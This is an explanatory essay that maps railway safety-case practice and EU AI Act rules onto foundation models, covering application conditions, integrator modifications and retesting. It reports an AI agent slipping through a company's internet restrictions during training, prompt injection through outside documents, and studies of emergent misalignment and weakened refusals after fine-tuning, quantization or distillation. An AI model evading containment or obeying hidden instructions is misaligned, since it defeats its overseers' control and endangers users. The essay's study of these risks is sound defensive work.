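Some applications have both a check on the model's output and a safe fallback if the output is rejected. Suppose a model drafts the control table for a station. A rule checker and an engineer with the signalling plan examine the draft, and if they reject it, the station keeps its present data. If one draft in 50 contains a dangerous error and the checks miss one error in 1,000, a dangerous table gets through once in 50,000 stations. This calculation fails if the checker shares the model's weaknesses. If the checker were a second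 language model that missed one in ten of the first model's errors, a dangerous table would get through once in 500 stations.

| Application | Safe state | Can something outside the model detect the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting interlocking data | Keep the present data | Yes, with rules and the signalling plan |
| Suggesting the order of trains to a signaller | Signals stay at red | Yes, the interlocking rejects conflicting routes |
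| Writing software on an isolated computer | Discard the result | Attempts to reach other computers, yes. Hidden faults in the software, only partly |
| Spotting obstacles for a driverless train | Stop the train, in most places | Only partly, because a missed obstacle raises no alarm |
| Advising patients | Often none | Rarely without an expert |
| Handling a company's e-mail and payments | Depends on the moment | Only for actions that someone has ruled out in advance |

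Refusing to answer can be unsafe when someone needs advice, so it is not always equivalent to a red signal. A person with chest pain who gets no answer may decide to wait until morning. The application can respond to chest pain with a fixed message to call an ambulance, but there is no such message for someone who wants to know tonight whether two medicines are safe together, and who may guess if the application doesn't answer.

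The problem is different for an open-ended agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions by itself, because stopping it partway may be unsafe. For example, if a monitor stops an agent while it is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database, doctors may find half the records in each database. The integrator can create a safe state by making the agent copy everything first and having a person delete the old database later. Many tasks can probably be arranged this way, but someone has to do it for each task, which makes the agent much less open-ended.

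An external check also has to withstand more from a capable agent than from a faulty switch. The checksums at station 4, for example, would not stop a sender that can calculate them itself. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the containment. This is sensible, and a safety case for the containment is more realistic than one for the model, since much of the containment consists of ordinary computers and networks. But the safety case would have to cover deliberate attacks as well as faults.

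### Machine learning in railway standards

EN 50716, the railway software standard, is cautious about artificial intelligence and machine learning, which it lists as item 13 in Table A.3, the table of software architecture techniques. The entry for Basic Integrity is a dash, which means the technique is neither recommended nor warned against. *AI in railway software*, a white paper from Critical Software, a company that sells software engineering, interprets the table as prohibiting machine learning in the software architecture at any SIL.

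An AI model used as a tool, for example to draft a control table, falls under the tool rules in clause 6.3 of EN 50129. According to the EVS notice, the draft amendment would make explicit that Table A.3 doesn't strictly apply to support tools. Of the five techniques in clause 6.3, verifying the output seems the most practical. A record of successful use is hard to build up when the model keeps changing, and nobody can yet develop a model to a SIL.

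The German research project safe.trAIn studied a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the track. The project partners assumed that only machine learning can currently do this, but railways have no safety standard for AI-based perception, according to the project's slides (safe.trAIn, 2025). In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe the main difficulty as linking machine learning to the railway's requirements and approval processes.

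The actuator's supplier would recognize the project's approach. The electrical engineering association VDE initiated a specification on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system has to work. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* describes a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to evidence. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the same train to illustrate a method in which engineers list the typical weaknesses of machine learning and systematically show that the system is free of them.

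The inspection company TÜV NORD then carried out a trial assessment of a safety case and reported that the technical system does not yet meet the functional requirements. It also explained that training is awkward to assess because nobody programs the function explicitly. Software tools derive it from example data, and a fault in these tools is harder to discover than in conventional development. Under clause 6.3, the provider of a foundation model would have to treat its whole training system as a tool that can directly affect safety.

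The train had one task, a known type of route and a defined set of conditions. A foundation model has none of these limits, so it is probably no easier to assess.

### Three application conditions for a model

A provider can at least tell integrators what to do. The following illustrative conditions use the template from clause 5.3.13 and concern a model that can operate other software through tools.

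| Field | Commands | Outside documents | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MOD-01 | MOD-02 | MOD-03 |
| Title | Check of every command | No changes after reading outside documents | Tested languages only |
| Origin | Analysis of what the model's outputs can trigger | Simulated attacks | Limits of the model tests |
| Hazard | The application carries out a harmful command that the model issued by mistake | The application follows harmful instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document | The application acts on a request that the model has misunderstood |
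| Receiver | Designer of the application | Administrator who sets access rights | Application engineer |
| Text | Before carrying out a command from the model, the application must compare it with a written list of permitted commands and values. The program that does this must not use an AI model. It must reject every command that is not on the list. | Once the model has received a document from outside the organisation, the application must block every tool that can send, change or delete data until the session ends. The next session must start without that document. | The application must reject every request that is not in English, French or German. |
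| Verification | Review of the program, and a test with forbidden commands | Test documents with hidden instructions, and a tool log that shows no blocked tool ran | Test requests in ten other languages |

An auditor could check compliance with all of these, and MOD-03 works like the temperature range of the actuator. MOD-01 is more awkward because the integrator has to write the list of permitted commands. The list is short for a station, but for an agent that handles all of a company's correspondence, it would either forbid most useful actions or be too long for anyone to review.

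Conditions on the use of a model's advice are hard to write this way. "A qualified person must check the model's answers where appropriate" is as vague as the condition on configuration data. A clear version might require a pharmacist to calculate each dose from the prescription before seeing the model's figure. That condition would apply only to pharmacies, so it belongs in a generic application safety case.

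*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) contains something close to an application condition. It outlines how a developer might argue that a research agent is honest because it learned through debates in which another AI system points out its flaws. The argument rests partly on the claim that the setting the agent works in tolerates some errors. A provider can assume this about its own laboratory, but it would have to pass the claim on to anyone else as a condition. An integrator whose application can't tolerate errors would then know that the argument doesn't cover it.

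Providers already issue several documents that overlap with such conditions:

| Document | Nearest railway equivalent | What the integrator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| System card, which reports tests and known risks of a model | Parts of the technical safety report | Precise limits of use |
| Usage policy, which lists forbidden uses | Application conditions | The hazard behind each rule, and a way to verify compliance |
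| Documentation for integrators under the EU AI Act | Definition of the system and its interfaces | Failure modes and failure rates |

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, with an exemption for some open-source models. Annex XII sets the minimum content of this information, including the intended tasks, the types of system into which the model can be integrated, acceptable uses, input and output formats, the maximum input size, and the type and origin of the training data.

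Annex XII covers only part of the minimum information that clause 6.2.3 of EN 50129, in the NEN text, requires for an untrusted component. It covers functions, interfaces and technical constraints reasonably well, but it deals with conditions of use mostly through the acceptable use policy and doesn't require a failure rate. An integrator who wanted to treat the model like the network switch would have to measure that rate in their own application or assume that the model can fail at any time.

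### Disputes about AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted too little of its substance. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. In much of the AI literature, they argue, the case for release rests on the developer having found nothing wrong with the finished model. They also criticise details, such as a claim in the template on cyberattacks that rests directly on evidence, without an argument that explains why the evidence supports it.

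The general criticism seems right, and it applies to the earlier proposals more than to OpenAI's guidelines, which at least begin during training. Feakins and colleagues go further and object to a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's development, because it would split up stages that affect each other. EN 50129 also splits safety cases, between product, application and site, and this works because application conditions link them. Separate cases for the stages of training could work the same way, but no one has yet shown which conditions would link them.

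Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he believes safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers would do better to concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that engineers have long warned against the kind written to confirm that a system is safe, which they call "paper safety". This answers Greenblatt's objection only if companies write proper safety cases, and the people who write them usually want the release to go ahead. The Cambrian project shows how an assessor's most serious observation can be closed without the evidence the assessor asked for.

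There is also disagreement about whether a safety case for a model alone makes sense. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that considers the whole system in its setting, including when the AI component is a general-purpose model. On this view, a provider's document can be one input to the integrator's safety case but can't replace the analysis of the application. A railway engineer would agree, since there is still work to do for station 4 even with a generic case for the actuator.

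Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, so multiplying it by a probability would not help. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. The integrator's customer can act as duty holder and set an acceptable rate for harm within an application, but there is no obvious duty holder for a catastrophe that affects everybody.

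OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for each training run, and that each of them be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site. The managers might include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A veto would give them more power than a railway assessor has, but a research head responsible for the run could not be the independent assessor under EN 50129, which bars members of the project team. By November 2026, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee decisions about risk. The committee is further from the project, though still inside the organisation. Mowshowitz doubts whether the September guidelines would be enough, but thinks that carrying them out in full would put the company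 far ahead of where it is.

Outside standards may follow, as Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal by OpenAI that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published. Unlike a tolerable hazard rate, a perplexity threshold would only determine when a developer starts writing the safety case. The standards body would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate.

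## When integrators change the model

A provider's safety case covers the model as the provider tested it, but integrators seldom use the model unchanged. For example, a company might use a model to draft control tables for railway stations, with a rule checker and an engineer examining each draft. The company would write standing instructions for the model, give it access to signalling plans, train it on old control tables and perhaps compress it to run on an office computer. After each step, the company would have to work out which of the provider's evidence it could still use.

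The railway distinction between configuration and modification applies fairly well to AI models. For the actuator's lamps, the supplier's list of permitted types determines whether a change counts as configuration or modification. System cards rarely contain such precise limits, so the integrator often has to decide.

### Six common changes

| Change | Example | Class | Provider's evidence that still applies | What the integrator must add |
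|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model reads before each request | The country's signalling principles | Configuration, if the provider tested varied prompts | Records of training, capability tests | Tests with these instructions |
| Retrieval: the application looks up documents and adds them to the request | The station's signalling plan | Configuration, if the documents are trustworthy | Records of training, capability tests | Tests with outdated and contradictory documents |
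| Tools: programs that the model can operate | Loading a draft into a simulator | Depends on what a wrong command can do | Records of training, tests of single answers | Analysis of every command the tool accepts |
| Fine-tuning: further training on the integrator's data | 5,000 old control tables | Modification | Records of the original training | New tests of behaviour, including refusals |
| Quantization: storing the weights at lower precision | A copy that fits on an office computer | Modification | Records of the original training | A comparison with the original, for quality and for safety |
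| Distillation: training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs | A small model that learned from the large one's tables | New product | None directly | A safety case of its own |

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. A system prompt does not change them, so whatever the provider has shown about the weights still holds. However, the provider counted wrong answers in tests that used other instructions. If the company's prompt requires every cell of the table to be filled in, the model may guess where it would otherwise have left a gap. Retrieval can also lead to wrong answers if a document is out of date.

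A claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability can cover a fine-tuned copy only if the provider's testers also tested the model after further training. Quantization is unlikely to add a capability, but it can weaken refusals, so the integrator has to consider capabilities and refusals separately.

### When a tool matters more than the weights

Suppose the company lets the model load its drafts into a simulator, where a wrong command wastes an afternoon at worst. A year later, someone connects the same tool to the interlocking. The weights have not changed, and the provider's figures for the model's errors are still correct. But if the tool bypasses the checks in the earlier example, a dangerous table gets through once in 50 stations instead of once in 50,000.

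The number of steps matters too. Suppose the model issues a wrong command once in 1,000 times, and an agent built on it issues 50 commands for each task. If the errors are independent, the share of tasks with at least one wrong command is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A provider that tested single answers can't vouch for tasks of this length, especially since an early mistake can cause later ones.

The written list of permitted commands required by condition MOD-01 offers a practical way to classify new tools. Adding a tool is configuration if it needs only commands and values already on the list, but it is a modification if someone has to extend the list, even though the model itself is unchanged.

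An integrator who uses only the vendor's official settings menu may still change a system's risks. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a personnel department that uses the vendor's interface to change how a recruiting system scores applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, without changing any code or training data. In railway terms, such a change is configuration only if the vendor assessed the whole range of settings that the menu allows.

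### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on harmless data changes a model's safety behaviour. They used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, with no safety-related questions. They trained each model five times on each collection, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events during training. Then they gave each trained model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

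Every fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original. Changing only the seed also made a difference. In the most extreme case, two copies of the Llama model fine-tuned with the same data and settings fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. An integrator therefore has to test the copy that will enter service, because another copy trained the same way may behave differently.

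In the same experiment, the researchers also kept the questions but replaced the human answers with the Llama model's own. The model's safety then declined only slightly, and with one collection it improved at first. New content therefore seems to harm safety more than the training process itself. This doesn't help the company much, because it wants the model to learn something new.

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on other tasks. Fraser and colleagues describe how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called "emergent misalignment". The training data were deliberately faulty, so this is weak evidence about ordinary business data. But old control tables also contain mistakes, and an integrator that tests only control tables would not notice if the model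 had become worse at other tasks.

Further training may not fully repair a model that narrow training has misaligned. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that describes images received a misalignment score of 95 for one answer after narrow training. Further training on harmless data lowered the score only to 55.

### Quantization and quality checks

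Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The rounding changes almost every weight, and integrators often check only whether the answers are still good.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined whether such a check is enough. He compared 51 combinations of model and number format, covering six models with up to seven billion weights. For each, he measured answer quality and how often the model refused harmful requests.

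Two common four-bit methods produced 11 of the combinations. In seven of these, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. In the worst case, the quality score rose by eight points. A team that tested safety only when quality dropped would have approved all seven.

Formats with five to eight bits did much better, changing the refusal rate by less than three points. A larger model may also lose less. The four-bit losses were 62 and 68 points for a model with one billion weights, 23 and 21 for one with three billion, and 16 and 12 for one with seven billion. The seven-billion model comes from a different developer, though, so size is not the only possible explanation.

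A single independent researcher did this work, and AI models judged the answers. A second judge agreed with the first on about 90% of 11,470 answers and left the list of dangerous combinations unchanged, so the main finding is probably sound for these models. The percentages are not a reliable guide to frontier models. Findings from other research are more mixed. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), moderate quantization may even make a model more resistant to attempts to get around its safeguards, and larger models behave more consistently across methods.

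Quantization can also be used to repair a model. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a method that restores a fine-tuned model's safety behaviour during quantization, which takes under 40 minutes on one graphics card for a model with seven billion weights. The repaired copy is another new version, though, and needs its own tests.

A quality check can be misleading in the same way after fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025) reports that models often followed prompts at least as well as before, while harmful behaviour returned. It concludes that tests at release are not enough if people adapt the model afterwards.

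### What a student model inherits

In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, helps train a smaller one, the student. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studied three such pairs, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each student had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained it further on harmless instructions with the teacher's help, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

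The results depended heavily on how the researchers formatted the training text, even though its content was the same each time. On one test, the Gemma student's rate rose from 16% to 51% with one format but only to 19% with another. On a different test, the Qwen student's rate went from 17.7% to either 30.8% or 17.8%, depending on the format. An integrator could easily leave the format to its software and never record it, and an assessor could not then know which result to expect.

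A student can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares students of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) with ordinary instruction-trained models. In one attack on private data, the students leaked information in 50% of cases and the ordinary models in 97%. But on harmless prompts, the students gave stereotyped answers in 10.5% of cases, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models. Neither group can simply be called safe, so an integrator needs the figures for its own hazards.

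Even a teacher model that gives safe answers may not make its students safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training three students on safe refusals that OpenAI's o1-mini wrote in reply to about 28,000 harmful prompts. As the title says, this compromised the students' safety. Traits can also pass from teacher to student through data unrelated to those traits, an effect that *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) discusses as "subliminal learning". An engineer who reads the training data may therefore find nothing wrong.

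Later safety training can recover some of the losses. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had generally become less safe, and that additional training made them refuse more reliably and give less harmful replies.

### A retest with 300 trials

Suppose the provider tested its model on 3,000 requests and saw no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate for requests of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The company fine-tunes the model, repeats 300 of the requests and also sees no failures. Its bound is 3/300, or 1%, ten times the provider's. It can't add the provider's other 2,700 results, because they came from a model it no longer uses.

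The last column shows how easily a test can miss a real deterioration, assuming the change has raised the failure rate to 0.5%.

| Failure-free trials on the changed model | Bound at 95% confidence | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | less than one in a million |

A test with 300 trials would still almost certainly reveal a drop in refusals like those after four-bit quantization, which were at least 12 points, but it can't support the provider's figure of 0.1%. For that, the company needs 3,000 new trials, which would take a person 100 hours to grade at two minutes per answer.

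The company could instead test with more relevant questions. If the provider tested general knowledge and the company tests control tables, 300 trials without a failure are better evidence about control tables than the provider's 3,000. The company would then have an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for its own task, but no bound for the requests it left out.

The company also has to avoid retraining the model until a copy passes. Suppose it trains five copies with different seeds, each with a true failure rate of 0.5%, and plans to use any copy that completes 300 trials without a failure. Each copy has about a 22% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%. The chosen copy therefore needs a fresh test that was not used to select it.

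### Who becomes the provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. In principle, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models).

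Under the guidelines' indicative criterion, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

Suppose the company's model has 100 billion weights and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a third is 10²⁵. The 5,000 control tables contain 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, or ten million in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token:

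6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is less than a millionth of the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Once a modification crosses the threshold, the modifier's duties also depend on the type of model. For an ordinary model, the modifier only has to document the modification and the data used for it. For a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models and has to notify the Commission.

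Article 25 deals with high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. A company becomes the provider of one in either of these ways, among others:

- It substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Schnurr's example of a change of purpose is a company that builds a tool for filtering CVs on top of a general chat system, which requires no training. The case is less clear when personnel staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs, or when an agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such agents.

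Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and either affects compliance or changes the assessed purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment, but according to the EU's general guide to product rules, the company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Clause 8.3 of the railway standard similarly requires only the appropriate part of the life cycle.

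A provider can avoid some reassessments by including planned changes in the initial assessment, much as a manufacturer might test the actuator down to −40 °C before any customer in a cold country orders it. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn in service.

The duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about what counts as a substantial modification.

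### Compute or effect on safety?

The one-third criterion and the railway's test can lead to opposite conclusions. Fine-tuning on 5,000 tables uses far less computation than the threshold, quantization needs little or no training, and adding a tool needs none. Yet all three can affect safety, as the experiments and the interlocking example show. Conversely, an integrator could exceed the threshold by training a model on a huge amount of text in another language, with little change in risk.

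In the Commission's defence, the criterion mainly determines who has to document a model, not whether an application is safe. An integrator can calculate whether a modification will meet the criterion before starting work, and a regulator can check the calculation. Clause 8.3, by contrast, relies on an engineer's judgement that a change does not affect safety, and that engineer may be under deadline pressure. The Commission also calls the criterion forward-looking, says that few modifications currently meet it, and may revise it.

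Regulators could also measure the change in behaviour. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares this approach with proxies such as computation and data. A regulator could look at differences in the two models' capabilities or in their answers to individual questions. This is closer to the railway's test than proxies are. But with a gap like the nine percentage points Fraser and colleagues found between two seeds, a company could fall on either side of a legal threshold by chance. The measurement would need repeated runs and a margin.

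An integrator should use the compute criterion to find out whether it has a provider's legal duties, and the change's effect on safety to decide what to retest.

### Similarly safe or safer models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign to demonstrate compliance, addresses the related question of when evidence for one model can serve for another. Signatories must normally bring in independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they can skip this if the model has already been shown to be comparably safe, or if they can't find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety framework and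 model report for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with a family of three models that a company trains and releases together. The company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller ones.

This is reasonable for dangers that grow with capability, such as help with a cyberattack, because the smaller model can probably do less. But it's a poor guide to everyday failures. The smallest model in Kadadekar's comparison lost the most refusals, and distilled students often behaved worse than before. A railway authority faces the same issue with a cheaper version of the actuator. It might accept the old analysis of the lamp circuits but would want to know whether the new self-test still finds the same faults.

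### When the provider changes the model

A company that accesses its model over the internet may find that the provider has changed it by replacing the weights, adjusting a filter or rewriting hidden instructions. Integrators protect themselves by pinning the version, which means requesting a particular version by its full name instead of the latest one. The pin serves the same purpose as the version number in the actuator's safety case, as long as the provider freezes the filters and instructions along with the weights.

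A company can pin a model version only until the provider retires it. A station can keep old circuit boards as spares for years, but a company that uses a hosted model can't keep a spare copy. When the version is retired, the company has to make a modification by the provider's deadline.

A new version of a model may not legally count as a new model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. For the company's own safety case, however, the retrained model is still a new version, and the old test results don't cover it.

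Schnurr describes how a routine update to one system can cause problems in another that uses its output. In his example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before an operation and another to warn staff if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system is more sensitive for patients with a high risk score. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, under a change plan that the initial assessment covered, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm thresholds were set for the old scores. If 200 out of 1,000 patients used to count as high-risk and only 120 do now (invented figures), the alarm has become less sensitive for 80 patients, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Station 7 had the same problem with the actuator's new processor.

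Somebody therefore has to pass on the news. A sensible contract would cover at least these events:

| Event | Who tells whom | What the message should contain |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Provider tells every integrator | Test results, altered conditions and the date of the change |
| New filter or hidden instructions | Provider tells every integrator that uses its servers | The kinds of request affected |
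| Retirement | Provider tells every integrator still using the version | The last day, the successor and how long both will run side by side |
| Failure in service | Integrator tells the provider | The request, the version and the settings |
| Change in the application's outputs | Integrator tells its customers and the owners of connected systems | What has shifted and which thresholds to check |

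The AI Act requires providers to keep their documentation for integrators up to date, but this does not guarantee that integrators will be warned before a change. In *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms for sharing information. These would help small integrators most, since a company with one product would struggle to negotiate a notice period with a large provider.

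### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers. The provider then sees the training data, can test the result and can refuse to run it. The provider may also carry more responsibility. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission notes that control of the weights can matter in deciding whether the provider or the customer made the modification.

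Screening the data isn't enough, however. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), filters can catch openly harmful examples but usually miss harmless-looking ones that weaken safety. A provider that wants its safety case to cover customers' copies would do better to test each copy after training, just as the actuator has to pass a full self-test after every repair.

A provider that releases open weights, which anyone can download, can still write application conditions, but it can't tell who has complied and can't recall a faulty version. A licence helps only a little. To count as free and open-source under the guidelines, it has to let anyone modify the model freely, though it may contain proportionate, safety-related restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to the public. Recipients must also generally be free to pass on modified copies under other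 terms, so a condition can be dropped at the second or third handover.

The provider of an open model without systemic risk is also exempt from writing the documentation for integrators if the licence qualifies and the provider doesn't charge for the model. An integrator may then receive little more than the weights.

Open weights do have advantages for a safety case. The company can keep its version indefinitely, examine it as closely as it wants and let an assessor repeat every test. It should run these tests on the compressed copy it will use, not only on the file it downloaded. Kadadekar mentions research by Egashira and colleagues showing that quantization can activate harmful behaviour that stayed hidden at full precision.

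A hosted model suits an integrator that depends on the provider's filters and can accept the provider's timetable. Open weights are a better choice if the application has to stay the same for ten years and the integrator is able to do the provider's share of the work.

### A procedure for integrators

An integrator could combine railway change control with the lessons of the experiments:

1. **Record the baseline.** The record covers the version of the weights, their number format, the system prompt, the document sources, the tools and the filters.
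2. **Classify the change.** If the verdict is "configuration", someone who didn't propose the change reviews the reason.
3. **Go through the provider's claims.** For each one, the team notes whether it still holds, needs a retest or no longer applies, and why.
4. **Fix the test in advance.** The team sets the number of trials and the pass mark before it sees any results.
5. **Test the copy that will enter service.** The test includes the application's own task, requests that the model should refuse and ordinary questions unrelated to the task.
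6. **Test the checks outside the model.** Someone feeds them wrong outputs on purpose, including any new commands.
7. **Settle the legal position.** The company records the computation it used and whether Article 25 applies.
8. **Release gradually.** The new version starts with a few users, the old one stays ready, and the company passes on any new conditions.

For the fine-tuned model that drafts control tables, most of the work is in the fifth step. A program can compare 3,000 drafts with tables that engineers have already approved, so people need to look only at the differences. The company could also test the model on 300 requests it should refuse and 300 ordinary questions, and grading the answers would take about 20 hours. This test would show if the model had become much worse at refusing. The company might still go ahead, because nobody sends harmful requests to a program that drafts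 control tables, but it would then have to record the absence of such requests as a condition of use.

Relying on this procedure is reasonable in applications of this kind. The rule checker and the engineer provide most of the protection, so the model's own failure rate only has to be moderately low, and a few thousand trials can show that. Most of the losses in the experiments were also large, so an integrator that tested refusals at all would have noticed them, but one that tested only quality would not.

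One objection to this procedure is that the tests cover only what the team thought of. Emergent misalignment was a surprise because it appeared in answers unrelated to the training data, and 300 ordinary questions are a small sample for detecting such a diffuse problem. Every update also restarts the count, so a company that retrains its model each week will soon be tempted to shorten the list. Without an effective check outside the model, for example in an application that advises patients, the procedure can at best bound the rate of dangerous answers at 0.1%, which could mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers in a million each year.

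Supporters could make their case with a blind trial, giving integrators a mixture of sound and deliberately weakened models and counting how many weakened ones pass the procedure. If the integrators caught all 30 weakened models, the share that passes would probably be below 10%, which is respectable for control tables but poor for medical advice. Opponents would have to find changed models that passed every step and then caused harm in service despite a working check outside the model. A single case would show that the danger is real, but they would need records from many integrators to show that it is common.
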